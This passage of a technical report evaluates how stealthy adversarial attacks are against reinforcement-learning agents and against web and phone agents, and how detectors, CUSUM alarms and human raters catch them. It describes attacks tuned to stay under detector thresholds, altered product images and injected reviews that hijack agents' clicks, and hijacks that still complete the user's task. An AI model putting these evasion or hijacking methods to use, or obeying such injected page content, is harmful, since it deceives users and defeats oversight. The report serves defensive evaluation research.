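where õ is an observation as the agent received it, aₜ is the action it took, and d is a measure of distance. Unlike TempAbs, this calculation does not need the clean version of the attacked frames, so a defender could use it while the agent is running.

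The error is hard to interpret until the evaluator compares it with errors on clean episodes that were not used for training. If the alarm threshold is the error that only 1% of clean frames exceed, a clean episode of 1,000 frames will still trigger about ten alarms (own arithmetic). For judging whole episodes, a threshold based on the largest error in each clean episode is better.

The choice of distance measure matters as much as the model. Suppose a 2 × 2 ball, 200 levels brighter than the background, appears ten pixels from its predicted position in an 84 × 84 frame. Eight pixels are wrong, but the average error over the frame is 0.23 levels, less than a quarter of the error from noise of ±1 on every pixel (own arithmetic). Comparing the positions of objects, or taking the largest error in any small region, would reveal the jump.

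Predicting future frames is harder in environments with a lot of randomness. Lin and colleagues used a frame-prediction model in another attack, which lures an agent into a chosen situation. The attack was less successful in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, and they attribute this to the games' random enemies, which made the predictions less accurate. Randomness would also make it harder for a defender to detect attacks, because large prediction errors in normal play obscure the errors an attack causes.

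The model can also adapt to the attack. If it receives altered frames as its history, it may carry a fixed pattern forward into its prediction, so the error is large only when the pattern first appears. A slow drift might never produce a large error. Predicting from frames several steps back makes a drift easier to detect, though predictions over longer intervals are usually less accurate.

Attackers can also optimise for a low prediction error. Wang and colleagues describe a version of the illusory attack that penalises the distance between the altered observation and a predicted one. An evaluator should test such an attack with a different prediction model from the one the attacker used. A low error doesn't mean the observations are true, since some attacks show false events that follow the environment's dynamics.

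### What to report alongside TempAbs

Three figures cover much of what TempAbs leaves out. Onset change is the average absolute change from the last clean frame to the first altered one. Peak change is the largest average change between any two successive frames, including when the attack starts and stops. The third figure is the share of the episode's frames that the attack alters. The table gives all three for a 1,000-frame episode in which the attack can begin after frame 200. The values are this report's own calculations, in levels out of 255 except for the last column.

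| Perturbation | TempAbs | Onset change | Peak change | Frames altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern of ±24 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 80% |
| Whole screen alternating between +24 and −24 | 48 | 24 | 48 | 80% |
| Whole-screen flash of +24 in one frame out of 50 | 0.96 | 24 | 24 | 1.6% |
| Slow swell to +24 and back, every 50 frames | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

The flash and the swell have the same TempAbs but very different peak changes. For attacks that may draw or move small objects, the evaluator should also calculate the peak within small windows. The blinking 8 × 8 patch, for example, has an average change of 0.75 over the whole frame but 48 within its own area.

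For an attack at selected moments, papers should also report the number of separate bursts and the length of the longest one. They should give one-step prediction error alongside its range on clean episodes, and describe the prediction model and distance measure used. None of these figures accounts for frequency, so a paper that claims people would not notice the attack should also state how many observations the agent receives per second and test whether people notice the attack in clips played at that rate.

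## Testing attacks against automatic detectors

A defender can monitor an agent with software that raises an alarm when prediction error, or any other measure of abnormality, crosses a threshold. Whether the detector catches an attack in a test depends on what data it reads, where the threshold is set, and whether anyone has tuned the detector to that attack.

### What detectors read

Some detectors check each observation on its own. They learn what clean observations look like, or how the victim's network responds to them, and flag any that differ. They can catch noise and strange patterns, but not an ordinary frame that appears at the wrong time.

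Other detectors compare each observation with a prediction. Visual Foresight, one of the defences that Tekgul and colleagues tested, predicts the current frame from the previous three frames and the agent's actions. It then uses the predicted frame to score both the action the agent chose and the action it would have chosen if it had seen that frame. It raises an alarm if the scores are far enough apart, so an odd-looking frame that doesn't change the agent's choice sets off no alarm.

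A third group of detectors monitors only the agent's actions. One example is AD3, built by Tekgul and colleagues. AD3 first learns the usual pattern of successive actions. It then measures how far normal games deviate from that pattern in a second set of clean episodes, and sets its threshold at a chosen percentile of those deviations. AD3 skips the opening steps, when the estimate for the current episode is unstable, and raises an alarm only if the divergence exceeds the threshold by a set margin during a time window. In the game Freeway, it made no errors in 12 of 15 tests. Attacked agents changed actions less often in Freeway than in the other games, which gave AD3 less information.

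### From anomaly scores to an alarm

Many detectors produce an anomaly score at every step and need a separate rule to decide when to raise the alarm. A common choice is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954. It keeps a running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k),

where xₜ is the latest score, m is the average score in clean episodes, and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold h.

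Suppose m is 0 and k is 0.5, and the first four scores are 0.2, 1.9, 0.1 and 2.5. The running totals are then 0, 1.4, 1.0 and 3.0. The effect of one high score soon fades, but a run of moderately high scores adds up. Because the total never falls below zero, a long clean period can't offset the high scores from a later attack. The plain sum in the likelihood-ratio test can fall below zero, so CUSUM is better suited to attacks that start partway through an episode.

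The threshold h sets the false-alarm rate. The evaluator runs clean episodes that were not used to train the detector, records the highest value of S in each, and chooses h so that only the desired share of these values exceed it. With 1,000 clean episodes and a target of 3%, the 30 highest values would exceed h. The 95% exact interval for the true false-alarm rate would then be about 2.0% to 4.3%, or 1.1% to 6.4% with only 200 episodes (own arithmetic).

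The threshold applies only to episodes of similar length, because S has more chances to cross it in a longer episode. If 3% of clean 300-step episodes raise an alarm, about 10% of clean 1,000-step episodes will at the same threshold (own arithmetic, assuming alarms are equally likely at any time).

Suppose clean scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For CUSUM with k = 0.5, a threshold of about 8.5 gives a 3% false-alarm rate over 1,000 steps. An attack that raises the average score by 1 sets off the alarm after about 17 steps, but one that raises it by 0.1 sets off the alarm in only about 13% of 1,000-step episodes (own arithmetic, using a standard approximation for CUSUM).

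### The illusory-attack framework

Franzmeyer and colleagues build the detector into the definition of the attack. The attacker minimises the victim's expected return, subject to

KL(ρ_clean ‖ ρ_attacked) ≤ ε.

Here ρ is the probability distribution of the victim's whole trajectory, and ε is the largest divergence allowed, not the budget for pixel changes. An attack within this limit is called ε-illusory, and one with a divergence of exactly zero is a perfect illusory attack.

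Their two-state example shows how much the attacker loses under this limit. The rare state has probability 1/3 and the common one 2/3. The published returns fit a reward of 2 for the right action in the rare state, 1/2 for the right action in the common state, and 0 for a wrong action (own inference). Without an attack, the expected return is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

The ordinary attack, which always shows the wrong state, cuts the return to 0 but swaps the two frequencies. The divergence is (ln 2)/3, or 0.231 nats (own calculation), although Franzmeyer and colleagues put it at about 0.11.

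The undetectable attack, which lies every time about the rare state and half the time about the common one, leaves three equally likely cases.

| True state | State shown | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Common | 1/3 | 0 |
| Common | Rare | 1/3 | 0 |
| Common | Common | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The victim still sees the rare state a third of the time, so the divergence is zero, and the expected return is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

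An attacker who accepts a little risk of detection can do more damage. Lying three-quarters of the time about the common state halves the remaining return, to 1/12, and produces a divergence of 0.057 nats. By the rule from Stein's lemma, a detector that knows both distributions would need about 81 episodes to cut its miss rate to 1%, compared with about 20 for the ordinary attack (own arithmetic).

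The framework assumes that the victim has no independent reward signal while it is running. In this example, anyone who could see the rewards would notice the average fall from 1 to 1/6, even though they could not detect the attack from the observations.

### Large changes that leave no statistical trace

A detector can only check whether the environment would normally produce the sequence it receives, so the size of a change matters only if it makes the sequence less normal.

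In CartPole, for example, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The pole starts with a slight lean, equally often to the left and right. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' perfect illusory attack, a pole that leans left appears to lean right by the same amount, and vice versa. From then on, the attacker ignores the real pole and uses the simulator to calculate how the false one would respond to the agent's actions. The agent balances the false pole while the real one falls. The observations have the same distribution as in a game without an attack, because the mirrored starting positions are as common as the originals and every later step follows the true dynamics.

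This attack requires an exact simulator and a symmetrical set of starting positions. Small errors in the simulator would leave evidence. If each observation varies randomly by one unit and the attacker's simulator is off by a tenth of a unit, each step adds about 0.005 nats of evidence, or 5 nats over 1,000 steps (own arithmetic, using the Gaussian formula).

Most attackers would therefore have to learn an approximate version, but the divergence of a whole trajectory is very hard to estimate because it requires averaging over every sequence of true states that could lie behind the observations shown. In training, Franzmeyer and colleagues replace it with the squared distance between the observation shown and the one that the environment's dynamics predict from the previous observation and action, averaged over the last 50 steps. The attacker is a trained agent, rewarded for harming the victim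 and penalised for this error. The weight on the penalty rises when the error is above the limit and falls when it is below.

This substitution is partly justified because, by the Gaussian formula, squared error is proportional to divergence if observations vary around the prediction with a fixed spread σ. But the training procedure doesn't use σ, and the limit on the error is not in nats. Readers can't use it in Pinsker's inequality to work out how detectable the attack is, so the learned attack has to be tested against an actual detector.

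### Detection in four environments

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on four simulated machines. The victims observed short lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds, rather than images. The detector, which Haider and colleagues published in 2023, learns a probabilistic model of the dynamics from clean episodes and scores each step by how unusual it is. Franzmeyer and colleagues added a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule and tuned it to a false-alarm rate of 3% per episode.

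They turned to detection partly because making the agent more robust worked poorly against large perturbations. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to observations so that small changes matter less, improved performance under attack by 61% on average at a budget of 0.05 but by only 15% at 0.2. The budget limits the L2 norm of each change, after scaling the observations by their largest value.

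The table gives the share of episodes that set off the alarm, followed by the victim's average return. Each figure is an estimate from 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. SA-MDP is the conventional attack from the study with human participants. SA-MDP and the ε-illusory attack each had a budget of 0.2, and the perfect illusory attack had a budget of 1.

| Environment | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
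|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 100%; −1,387 | 3.6%; −980 | 3.0%; −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%; 500 | 100%; 9.3 | 3.7%; 11.0 | 3.1%; 30.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%; 2,595 | 100%; −1,644 | 0%; −241 | 2.9%; 5.9 |
| Hopper | 2.8%; 958 | 95.6%; −762 | 1.6%; −261 | 3.1%; 679 |

The detector caught nearly every SA-MDP episode but flagged ε-illusory episodes at about the same rate as clean ones, within roughly a percentage point, except in HalfCheetah, where it flagged none. The illusory attacks still did serious harm, and in CartPole the ε-illusory attack was almost as damaging as SA-MDP.

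Even with a smaller budget, the conventional attack SA-MDP was much easier to detect than the ε-illusory attack. In CartPole, the detector flagged 80.5% of episodes under SA-MDP at a budget of 0.05, but only 3.7% under the ε-illusory attack at four times that budget.

In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, the perfect attack lowered the return by only 29% (own arithmetic), whereas the ε-illusory attack pushed it below zero. Guaranteeing zero divergence can therefore limit the damage an attack does. But in Pendulum the perfect attack did more damage than the ε-illusory one, perhaps because it could make larger changes.

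In CartPole, the agent earns one point for each step the pole stays up, so its scores also give the episode lengths, which are 500 steps for clean episodes and about 11 for ε-illusory ones. The detector did not use episode length. A monitor that measured only this would catch virtually every attack, but only after the pole had fallen.

### Damage that escapes detection

If an alarm stops an attack before it does any harm, only undetected episodes count. Suppose also that damage and detection are independent, so that the detector is no more likely to flag a bad episode than a mild one. The expected damage per episode is then

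(R_nat − R_atk) × (1 − detection rate).

In Hopper, SA-MDP lowers the return by 1,719.6, but only 4.4% of its episodes escape detection, so its adjusted damage is about 76. The ε-illusory attack lowers the return by 1,219.0, and 98.4% of its episodes escape detection, so its adjusted damage is about 1,200. SA-MDP does 41% more damage than the ε-illusory attack before the adjustment and about 94% less after it (own arithmetic).

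Detection is probably not independent of the damage an attack does, because an attack that makes the robot fall quickly may also produce stranger observations. If the undetected SA-MDP episodes were mostly mild, the true figure would be below 76. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid assuming independence by scoring each flagged episode as zero, and other evaluators should do the same when they have data for individual episodes.

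The other assumption, that an alarm prevents all the damage, favours the defender. An alarm on step 250 of a 300-step episode prevents very little. Papers should therefore report when each alarm occurs and how much reward was lost before it.

An attacker who expects a detector would also choose a different budget. With a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.2, SA-MDP does less than half as much damage in Hopper, but the detector catches only 87.4% of episodes, so the adjusted damage rises from 76 to about 103. In Pendulum it rises from zero to about 144 (own arithmetic). Comparing attacks at one fixed budget can therefore make a conventional attack look weaker than it would be if the attacker chose the budget carefully. Each attack should be tested at the budget that gives it the highest adjusted damage, though in this case the ε-illusory attack would still score much higher.

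### Detectors that read one state at a time

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tests its attack, AAT, against two detectors in Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. EPS-AD scores each game state and measures how far the scores of suspect states are from those of natural ones. LR examines the neural network's layers, because attacks disturb some more than others. Each detector examined 1,000 altered states from every attack, and the authors conclude that AAT can effectively evade both.

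The detection rate in this test is the share of altered states that the detector caught. Clean states don't enter the calculation, so a low rate could come from a detector that almost never raises an alarm. The paper also describes AAT's perturbations as smaller than those of the other attacks, which may explain why the detectors caught them less often.

Tests with a detector that examines each state separately can't show whether AAT's reliance on earlier perturbations makes the attack easier or harder to notice. In the Atari tests, a state is a stack of four frames, so the detectors examine only a brief moment of play at a time.

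A detector that rarely flags single attacked states can still catch an attack over a whole episode. Suppose it flags 1% of attacked states and 0.1% of clean ones. A 1,000-step episode then contains about ten flagged states if it is attacked and about one if it is not. If the defender raises an alarm at five or more flagged states, the detector catches 97% of attacked episodes, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% (own arithmetic, assuming independent states). Successive game states are similar, so a real detector would do less well, but readers can't tell how much less from a paper that reports only single-state results.

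### Abnormal actions in a team

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* presents AdapAM, an attack on teams of agents. At each step, AdapAM picks one agent and alters its observation to provoke a harmful action. The detector, from 2023, predicts how likely each action is in the current game state and scores how normal the agents' actual actions are. If the detector reads the true state instead of the altered observations, it has the independent information a monitor needs to treat a changed action as evidence of an attack.

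The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacks caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Across eight environments, AdapAM scored between 0.36 and 0.71, where lower means harder to detect. MASafe, which adds random changes to every agent's observations, scored between 0.82 and 0.92. AdapAM had the lowest score in every environment.

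It is hard to tell from an F1 score how stealthy an attack is. A score of 0.36 could mean that the detector catches 22.5% of attacks and 90% of its alarms are real, or that it catches 90% of attacks and 22.5% of its alarms are real. The score also depends on how many of the test cases are attacks. If half of them are, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, which is higher than AdapAM's score in six of the eight environments (own arithmetic).

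This dependence could explain part of AdapAM's advantage. If the detector judges agents one by one and the attack alters all of them, every alarm is correct. MASafe's F1 score of 0.91 in the largest battle would then correspond to a recall of about 83%. If the detector had the same recall and a 5% false-alarm rate against an attack on one agent in a team of 27, false alarms on the other 26 would lower the F1 score to 0.53 (own arithmetic). AdapAM did have its two lowest scores in the environments with the most agents. Reporting the detection rate for attacked agents separately from the false-alarm rate for the others would remove this ambiguity.

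The same tests also give direct evidence that a smaller perturbation can be easier to detect. In all eight environments, the rival attack Lin makes smaller changes than another rival, AMCA, measured by the L∞ norm, but is detected with a higher F1 score. In the football task with three attackers and one defender, for example, Lin has a perturbation size of 0.15 and an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for AMCA. Lin attacks a fixed agent, while AMCA looks for the important ones. Like AD3, this detector responds to actions, not to the size of the perturbation.

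### Retuning the detector

A low detection rate applies only to the detector tested, as the evaluator ran it. Two detectors that read the same thing may respond to different signs, and one detector can perform very differently against similar attacks. With the detector Visual Foresight, Tekgul and colleagues' Pong agent kept its perfect score of 21 under a standard attack that calculates a new perturbation for every state. The agent lost every point under an attack with the same budget that adds one precomputed perturbation to every state.

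Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the limit on their attack to the detector's sensitivity in each environment. Their results therefore show that an attacker who can practise against a detector can stay below its threshold, but not that the same attack would escape a detector the attacker hadn't practised against.

On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of clean episodes but none of the ε-illusory ones. With 1,000 episodes, that gap is far too large to be chance (own arithmetic). The attacked episodes looked more normal than the clean ones, perhaps because a robot that barely moves is easy to predict. A detector that also flagged unusually low scores might catch some of the attacked episodes.

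Retuning a detector can help it catch many more attacks, even when the anomaly scores stay the same. In the earlier CUSUM example, an attack that raised the average score by 0.1 set off the alarm in only 13% of episodes, because the allowance of 0.5 subtracted more at each step than the attack added. If the defender averages all 1,000 scores and keeps the false-alarm rate at 3%, the detector catches 90% of the same attacks (own arithmetic). But this alarm can only come after the episode ends, so the defender has to decide whether a late alarm is useful.

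A fair test of stealth therefore gives the defender a chance to respond:

1. Fix the attack, including its budget and any limit on divergence, and generate attacked episodes.
2. Train a new detector on some of these episodes together with clean ones. Let it read everything that the chosen observer could see, in sequence.
3. Set the threshold on separate clean episodes, then test on attacked and clean episodes that played no part in training or tuning. Divide the data by episode, because neighbouring frames are so alike that splitting them would let the detector recognise episodes it has already seen.
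4. Report the detection rate at several false-alarm rates, such as 1%, 3% and 10%, with the time to alarm.

If the retuned detector still flags attacked and clean episodes about equally often, the claim of stealth is much stronger. It takes about 1,250 attacked and 1,250 clean episodes to show that two flag rates near 3% differ by at most 2 percentage points, using the same equivalence formula as for human studies (own arithmetic).

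Anyone who claims that a detector works has to test it against attackers who adapt to it. Tekgul and colleagues note that several detectors for altered images did badly against attackers who designed their perturbations to evade them. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knew about AD3 could avoid it by altering fewer frames, although the attack would then do less damage. To measure how much less, researchers can train the attacker against the detector and record how much return the victim loses.

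Retuning a detector that reads only the victim's observations and actions doesn't help against a perfect illusory attack, because their distribution is the same with and without the attack. The defender needs information that the attacker doesn't control, such as readings from a second sensor, the true rewards or the length of the episode.

### When attacks are rare

A detector that does well in a test can still be hard to use, because attacks are much more common in tests than in real operation. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is under attack, and the detector catches every attack with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Out of 100,000 episodes, it raises 100 correct alarms and 2,997 false ones, so only about 3% of its alarms are real. If half the episodes were attacks, as they might be in a test, 97% of its alarms would be real (own arithmetic).

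In general,

share of alarms that are real = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f],

where p is the share of episodes under attack, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real when one episode in 1,000 is under attack, f has to fall to about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low takes about 3,000 clean episodes in a row without a single alarm (own arithmetic, 95% confidence).

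Lowering f also raises the threshold, which lets more attacks through. An attack that a detector always catches at a 3% false-alarm rate may often go undetected at 0.1%, so a paper that tests only at 3% may understate the attack's stealth in practice.

Checking each alarm with a second detector can help. If the second detector also catches every attack and has its own 3% false-alarm rate, only about 90 of the 2,997 false alarms would remain, and 53% of the remaining alarms would be real (own arithmetic). This works only if the detectors make mistakes on different episodes. Two models of the same dynamics would probably both flag an unusual game without an attack, but a detector that reads frames and a monitor that reads actions are less likely to do so.

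## Measuring stealth against agents that read screens and web pages

Some agents operate a web browser or phone for a user, repeatedly looking at the screen and choosing what to click or type until the task is done. Web pages and apps contain a lot of material from strangers, such as advertisements, product photos and reviews, so an attacker can often show the agent something new without changing anything the site's owner made. The user may never look at the page but will probably see the result, so an evaluation has to test both whether the altered page looks suspicious and whether the result does.

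### From a screenshot to a click

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a cheap, brightly coloured guitar. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, describe four steps that turn the page into a click:

1. The agent's software takes a screenshot and lists the elements that can be clicked, giving each one a label such as A, B or C.
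2. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, reads the request, the screenshot and the list. It writes a reply that may explain its reasoning before naming an action and a label.
3. Ordinary code searches the reply for the action, the label and any text to type, and discards the rest.
4. The browser carries out the action on whichever element has that label. The page changes and the process starts again.

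Other agents give a position on the screen instead of a label.

An attack can fool the model in step 2 and still fail to control the browser. For example, the attacker's guitar might be item C on the page used to prepare the attack but item D when the user visits. If the attack makes the model answer "C", the browser clicks on somebody else's guitar.

Han and colleagues built WebMirage, an attack that alters one product photo so that the agent chooses that product. They prepared each photo using many rearranged versions of the page, and counted a success only when the browser clicked on the attacker's item. Across 2,250 tasks and four agent set-ups, WebMirage succeeded 91.9% of the time on average. The best of three earlier attacks, which is designed to produce the same reply on every page, succeeded 17.4% of the time.

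*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how often an attack changes an agent's description of its next action with how often it changes the agent's final choice. The paper tested SeeAct, an agent that first describes its next action in words and then calls the model again to pick the matching page element. When SeeAct used the model Phi-4, the paper's version of the WebInject attack changed the description in 81.6% of tasks but the final choice in only 17.2%. Reporting only the first rate would greatly overstate the harm. Even the second rate comes from saved screenshots, so no browser acted on the choice.

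More conspicuous attacks tend to control the browser more often. WebMirage succeeded 62.8% of the time when the altered photo filled 2% of the screenshot, and 97.4% when it filled 10%. On shopping sites, raising the budget from 8 to 16 levels increased its success rate from 73.2% to 93.8%. Han and colleagues say the budget helps keep the photo looking like the original, but they provide only sample screenshots and report no test of whether people would notice the change. Without such a test, their strong evidence that WebMirage can control the browser tells us very little about its stealth.

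### Faint changes and content that belongs

WebMirage makes faint changes to a photo, while other attacks add visible content that looks as if it belongs there. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper with the same title, gives the example of an agent looking for reviews of a product's battery life. One review contains the words "Add to Cart", and the agent puts the product in the basket. The whole review is visible, so the attack relies on people not finding it odd.

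The web attack by Dai and colleagues combines the two methods. It starts with a region an outsider could legitimately control, such as an advertisement of about 300 × 300 pixels. An image-generating model repaints the region so that it still resembles an advertisement. The attack then changes the darkest 30% of the region's pixels by up to 16 levels.

A faint change has to be indistinguishable from the original, while visible content only has to be non-suspicious, in the terms of Gilmer and colleagues. A new advertisement may differ from the old one in every pixel without arousing suspicion, but changing a few words of a genuine review may make it look very strange to readers.

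### Why whole-screen SSIM misleads

Most attacks on web pages alter only a small part of the screen, so they can score close to 1, as the false ball did. If a pop-up covers 2% of a screenshot, every window inside it scores zero, and the rest of the page is unchanged, the average is 0.98. Including the windows that straddle the pop-up's edge raises the affected share only to about 2.3%, for 11 × 11 windows on a screenshot of 1,280 × 720 pixels (own arithmetic).

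The table compares the pop-up with three other changes. All the scores are this report's own calculations and exclude windows that straddle an edge. The photo is the textured patch with a variance of 2,000 from the earlier SSIM examples.

| Change | Share of screen | SSIM inside the changed area | SSIM of the whole screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up that scores zero | 2% | 0 | 0.98 |
| New advertisement that scores zero | 10% | 0 | 0.90 |
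| Random noise of ±16 on a textured photo | 2% | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| Random noise of ±4 on a flat light-grey page | 100% | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Anyone looking at the page would notice the pop-up, yet it scores far higher than the faint noise. Participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment usually missed pixel changes the size of that noise.

Scoring only the altered region solves part of the problem. The evaluator averages the windows centred inside the region and reports the region's size and position alongside the score. The pop-up scores zero, which exposes it, but the new advertisement also scores zero even though it may look normal. Regional similarity is therefore useful for faint changes to an existing picture, but not for content that replaces it.

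LPIPS scores also depend on whether they cover the full screenshot or only the altered region. Dai and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.068 for their attack, 0.093 for a pop-up and 0.275 for WebInject, which adds noise to the whole page, but they do not state which area these scores cover. A 300 × 300 region is about 10% of a 1,280 × 720 screenshot. If 0.068 is an average over the whole screen, the distance inside the region would be roughly 0.7, a severe alteration (own arithmetic, treating the rest of the page as unchanged). If 0.068 covers only the region, the alteration would be mild.

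### Less suspicious than a pop-up

Dai and colleagues also showed their attack to 30 people. Each participant saw ten pairs of screenshots, one with the new attack and one with an older attack, and chose the screenshot in each pair that looked malicious. Each participant saw every older attack in two pairs, so each older attack was compared with the new one 60 times.

| Older attack | Picked as malicious | New attack picked instead |
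|---|---|---|
| Naive attack (a plain written instruction) | 54 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Context Ignoring (another written instruction) | 59 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Pop-up | 52 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| EIA (an instruction added to the page) | 58 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| WebInject (noise over the whole page) | 55 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

Participants picked the new attack 22 times out of 300, or 7.3% (own arithmetic). The paper's text gives the number as 8, but that counts only the pop-up comparison.

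These results are good evidence that the new attack looks less suspicious than the older ones, but they don't show that people would miss it. Dai and colleagues don't describe a comparison with a clean page or an option to answer "neither" or "both". A participant who found both screenshots suspicious still had to choose one, and would naturally choose the more suspicious one. Four of the five older attacks also put readable instructions on the page, so they set a low standard.

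Viewers' choices between two attacks reveal little about how suspicious either one is on its own. Suppose the suspicion a page raises varies from page to page along a normal curve. Since viewers picked the pop-up as more suspicious in 52 of 60 comparisons, its average suspicion would be about 1.57 standard deviations above the new attack's. Now suppose viewers see one page at a time and flag 5% of clean pages. The study's result would be the same whether the new attack is no more suspicious than a clean page or 2 standard deviations more suspicious. In the first case, viewers would flag the new attack 5% of the time and the pop-up 47% of the time. In the second, they would flag the new attack 64% of the time and the pop-up 97% of the time (own arithmetic).

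The measured stealth of an attack also depends on which pages evaluators choose. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can leave a noticeable patch on a simple, light-coloured background, and show one example. A study using only dark, detailed advertisements would miss this weakness. Evaluators should test stealth on a random sample of the pages they used to measure the attack's success, or report results separately for plain and detailed backgrounds.

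### Rating whether content belongs

Guo and colleagues used plausibility ratings instead of forced choices. They began with 96 screenshots from ten phone apps and produced 1,111 altered versions, in which user content such as a comment or review was meant to make the agent take a particular action. Across five models, the attacks succeeded on between 23.0% and 30.2% of the altered versions. Each test consisted of one screenshot and one action, so the results don't show what would have happened later in the task.

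Three people then rated 100 of these screenshots, mixed with 100 from an earlier attack called AgentHazard. They used a scale from 1 (clearly fabricated) to 5 (indistinguishable from a real app) to score visual style, position, meaning and how easily they could tell that someone had modified the screen. The new attack averaged 3.02 and AgentHazard 2.52.

A difference of half a point is unlikely to be chance, but better-written content may not explain all of it. The two sets started from different screenshots. Guo and colleagues also used an image-editing model to paint their own text into the screen but a simpler drawing program for AgentHazard's text, so the raters may partly have been comparing the two tools.

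A real attacker would need neither tool. They would post a review, and the app would display it in the same font and position as any other review. Ratings of visual style and position would then be of little use, and the meaning of the words would matter most. The new attack did worst on meaning, at 2.77. Raters also agreed least on meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The alpha for the overall rating was 0.15. With agreement this low, a single screenshot's rating is mostly noise, though averages over 100 screenshots can still be informative.

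*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that attacks on phone agents looked more convincing than their requests were plausible. The attacks use either text in an email, message or post, or a fake dialog box inside an app. Ten people rated 20 successful attacks from 1 to 5. Appearance scored 4.3 for text and 4.7 for dialogs, while the plausibility of the request scored only 3.2 and 3.4.

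Neither study describes including genuine content among the rated items, so the scores have no reference point. Real advertisements and reviews can be clumsy, pushy or off topic. A score of 3.02 would be impressive if genuine reviews averaged 3.1 with the same raters, but the attack would stand out if they averaged 4.6. A rating study should mix attacks with genuine posts or advertisements from the same part of the same app and report the difference in average scores.

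Guo and colleagues also conclude that realism does not predict whether an attack works. Across 200 screenshots, the correlation between realism and success was −0.03. But a language model assigned the realism scores, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.29 with people's ratings. Given that weak agreement and the sample size, the correlation between human ratings and success could still be as high as about 0.4 (own arithmetic, assuming that the model's rating errors are unrelated to success). The result is evidence against assuming that convincing-looking attacks work best, but it doesn't establish that appearance is irrelevant.

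### A filter that looks for edited screens

Guo and colleagues also asked a small vision-language model whether each screenshot was an authentic, unmodified app screen. The model flagged 652 of the 1,111 attacked screenshots (58.7%), but also 35 of the 96 clean ones (36.5%). These rates give a sensitivity index d′ of about 0.57 (own arithmetic), compared with 1.30 for people watching the conventional attack in the study by Franzmeyer and colleagues. A filter that blocks more than a third of ordinary screens would be unusable on a phone.

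Results varied a lot between apps. On Spotify, the filter flagged 74% of attacks and 70% of clean screens, so it could barely tell them apart. On Amazon, it flagged 44% of attacks and no clean screens, but there were at most ten clean Amazon screenshots, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 31% (own arithmetic, 95% exact interval).

The prompt told the filter to look at fonts, colours, alignment and other signs of editing. An image-editing model had repainted every attacked screenshot, but the clean ones were unedited. In some cases, the filter may therefore have detected the repainting rather than the attack, and those signs would be absent if an app displayed the attacker's text normally. Passing clean screenshots through the same editor, with harmless text in place of the attack, would show which of the two the filter detected.

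The wording of the attacks also seems to have affected the filter. It flagged 78% of attacks that tried to make the agent end its task early, but only 41% of those that tried to make it follow another user. Guo and colleagues suggest that the first kind reads like an instruction, while the second resembles ordinary app content. A better filter might compare what the content asks for with what the user asked for, instead of looking for signs of editing.

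### Noticing without being asked

People who are asked which page looks malicious know that there is something to find. Most users of an agent get no such warning. They may glance at the screen now and then, or do something else until the agent finishes. A test of whether people notice an attack unprompted should therefore give them a realistic reason to watch, such as checking that the agent books the right hotel, without mentioning attacks.

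After the run, the researcher can first ask the participant how it went, then whether anything on the screen seemed unusual. Only after that should the researcher show the altered region and ask whether the participant saw it. The first answer measures whether participants notice the attack without prompting. The last helps to distinguish people who saw the content and thought it normal from people who never looked at it. A more attentive user might notice an attack that participants missed only because they didn't look.

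To measure the false-alarm rate, a second group should watch runs without an attack. Each participant can give only one unprompted answer, because the questions make them suspicious of anything they see next, so the test needs many participants. If none of 30 participants mentions the attack, the true rate of noticing could still be about 10%. To show that the rate is below 5%, at least 59 participants must watch the attack and none may notice it (own arithmetic, one-sided 95% confidence).

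### Hiding the result from the user

A user who never sees the page may still discover an attack because the agent didn't do what they asked. Jin and colleagues measure the Stealth Hijacking Rate, the share of successful attacks after which the agent still completes the user's original task. They count only tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and they exclude attacks meant to stop the task, since those succeed only if the task fails.

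Their system, MobileProbe, tracks where an agent goes during a normal run, chooses a screen for the attack, and rewrites the content until the attack works or 15 tries have failed. The table compares it with PAIR, an older attack-refinement method that Jin and colleagues adapted to phones.

| Agent | Tasks completed without attack | Stealth Hijacking Rate, MobileProbe | Stealth Hijacking Rate, adapted PAIR |
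|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.6% | 68.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro with UI-Ins-7B | 56.6% | 65.4% | 51.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 26.5% | 46.4% | 46.3% |

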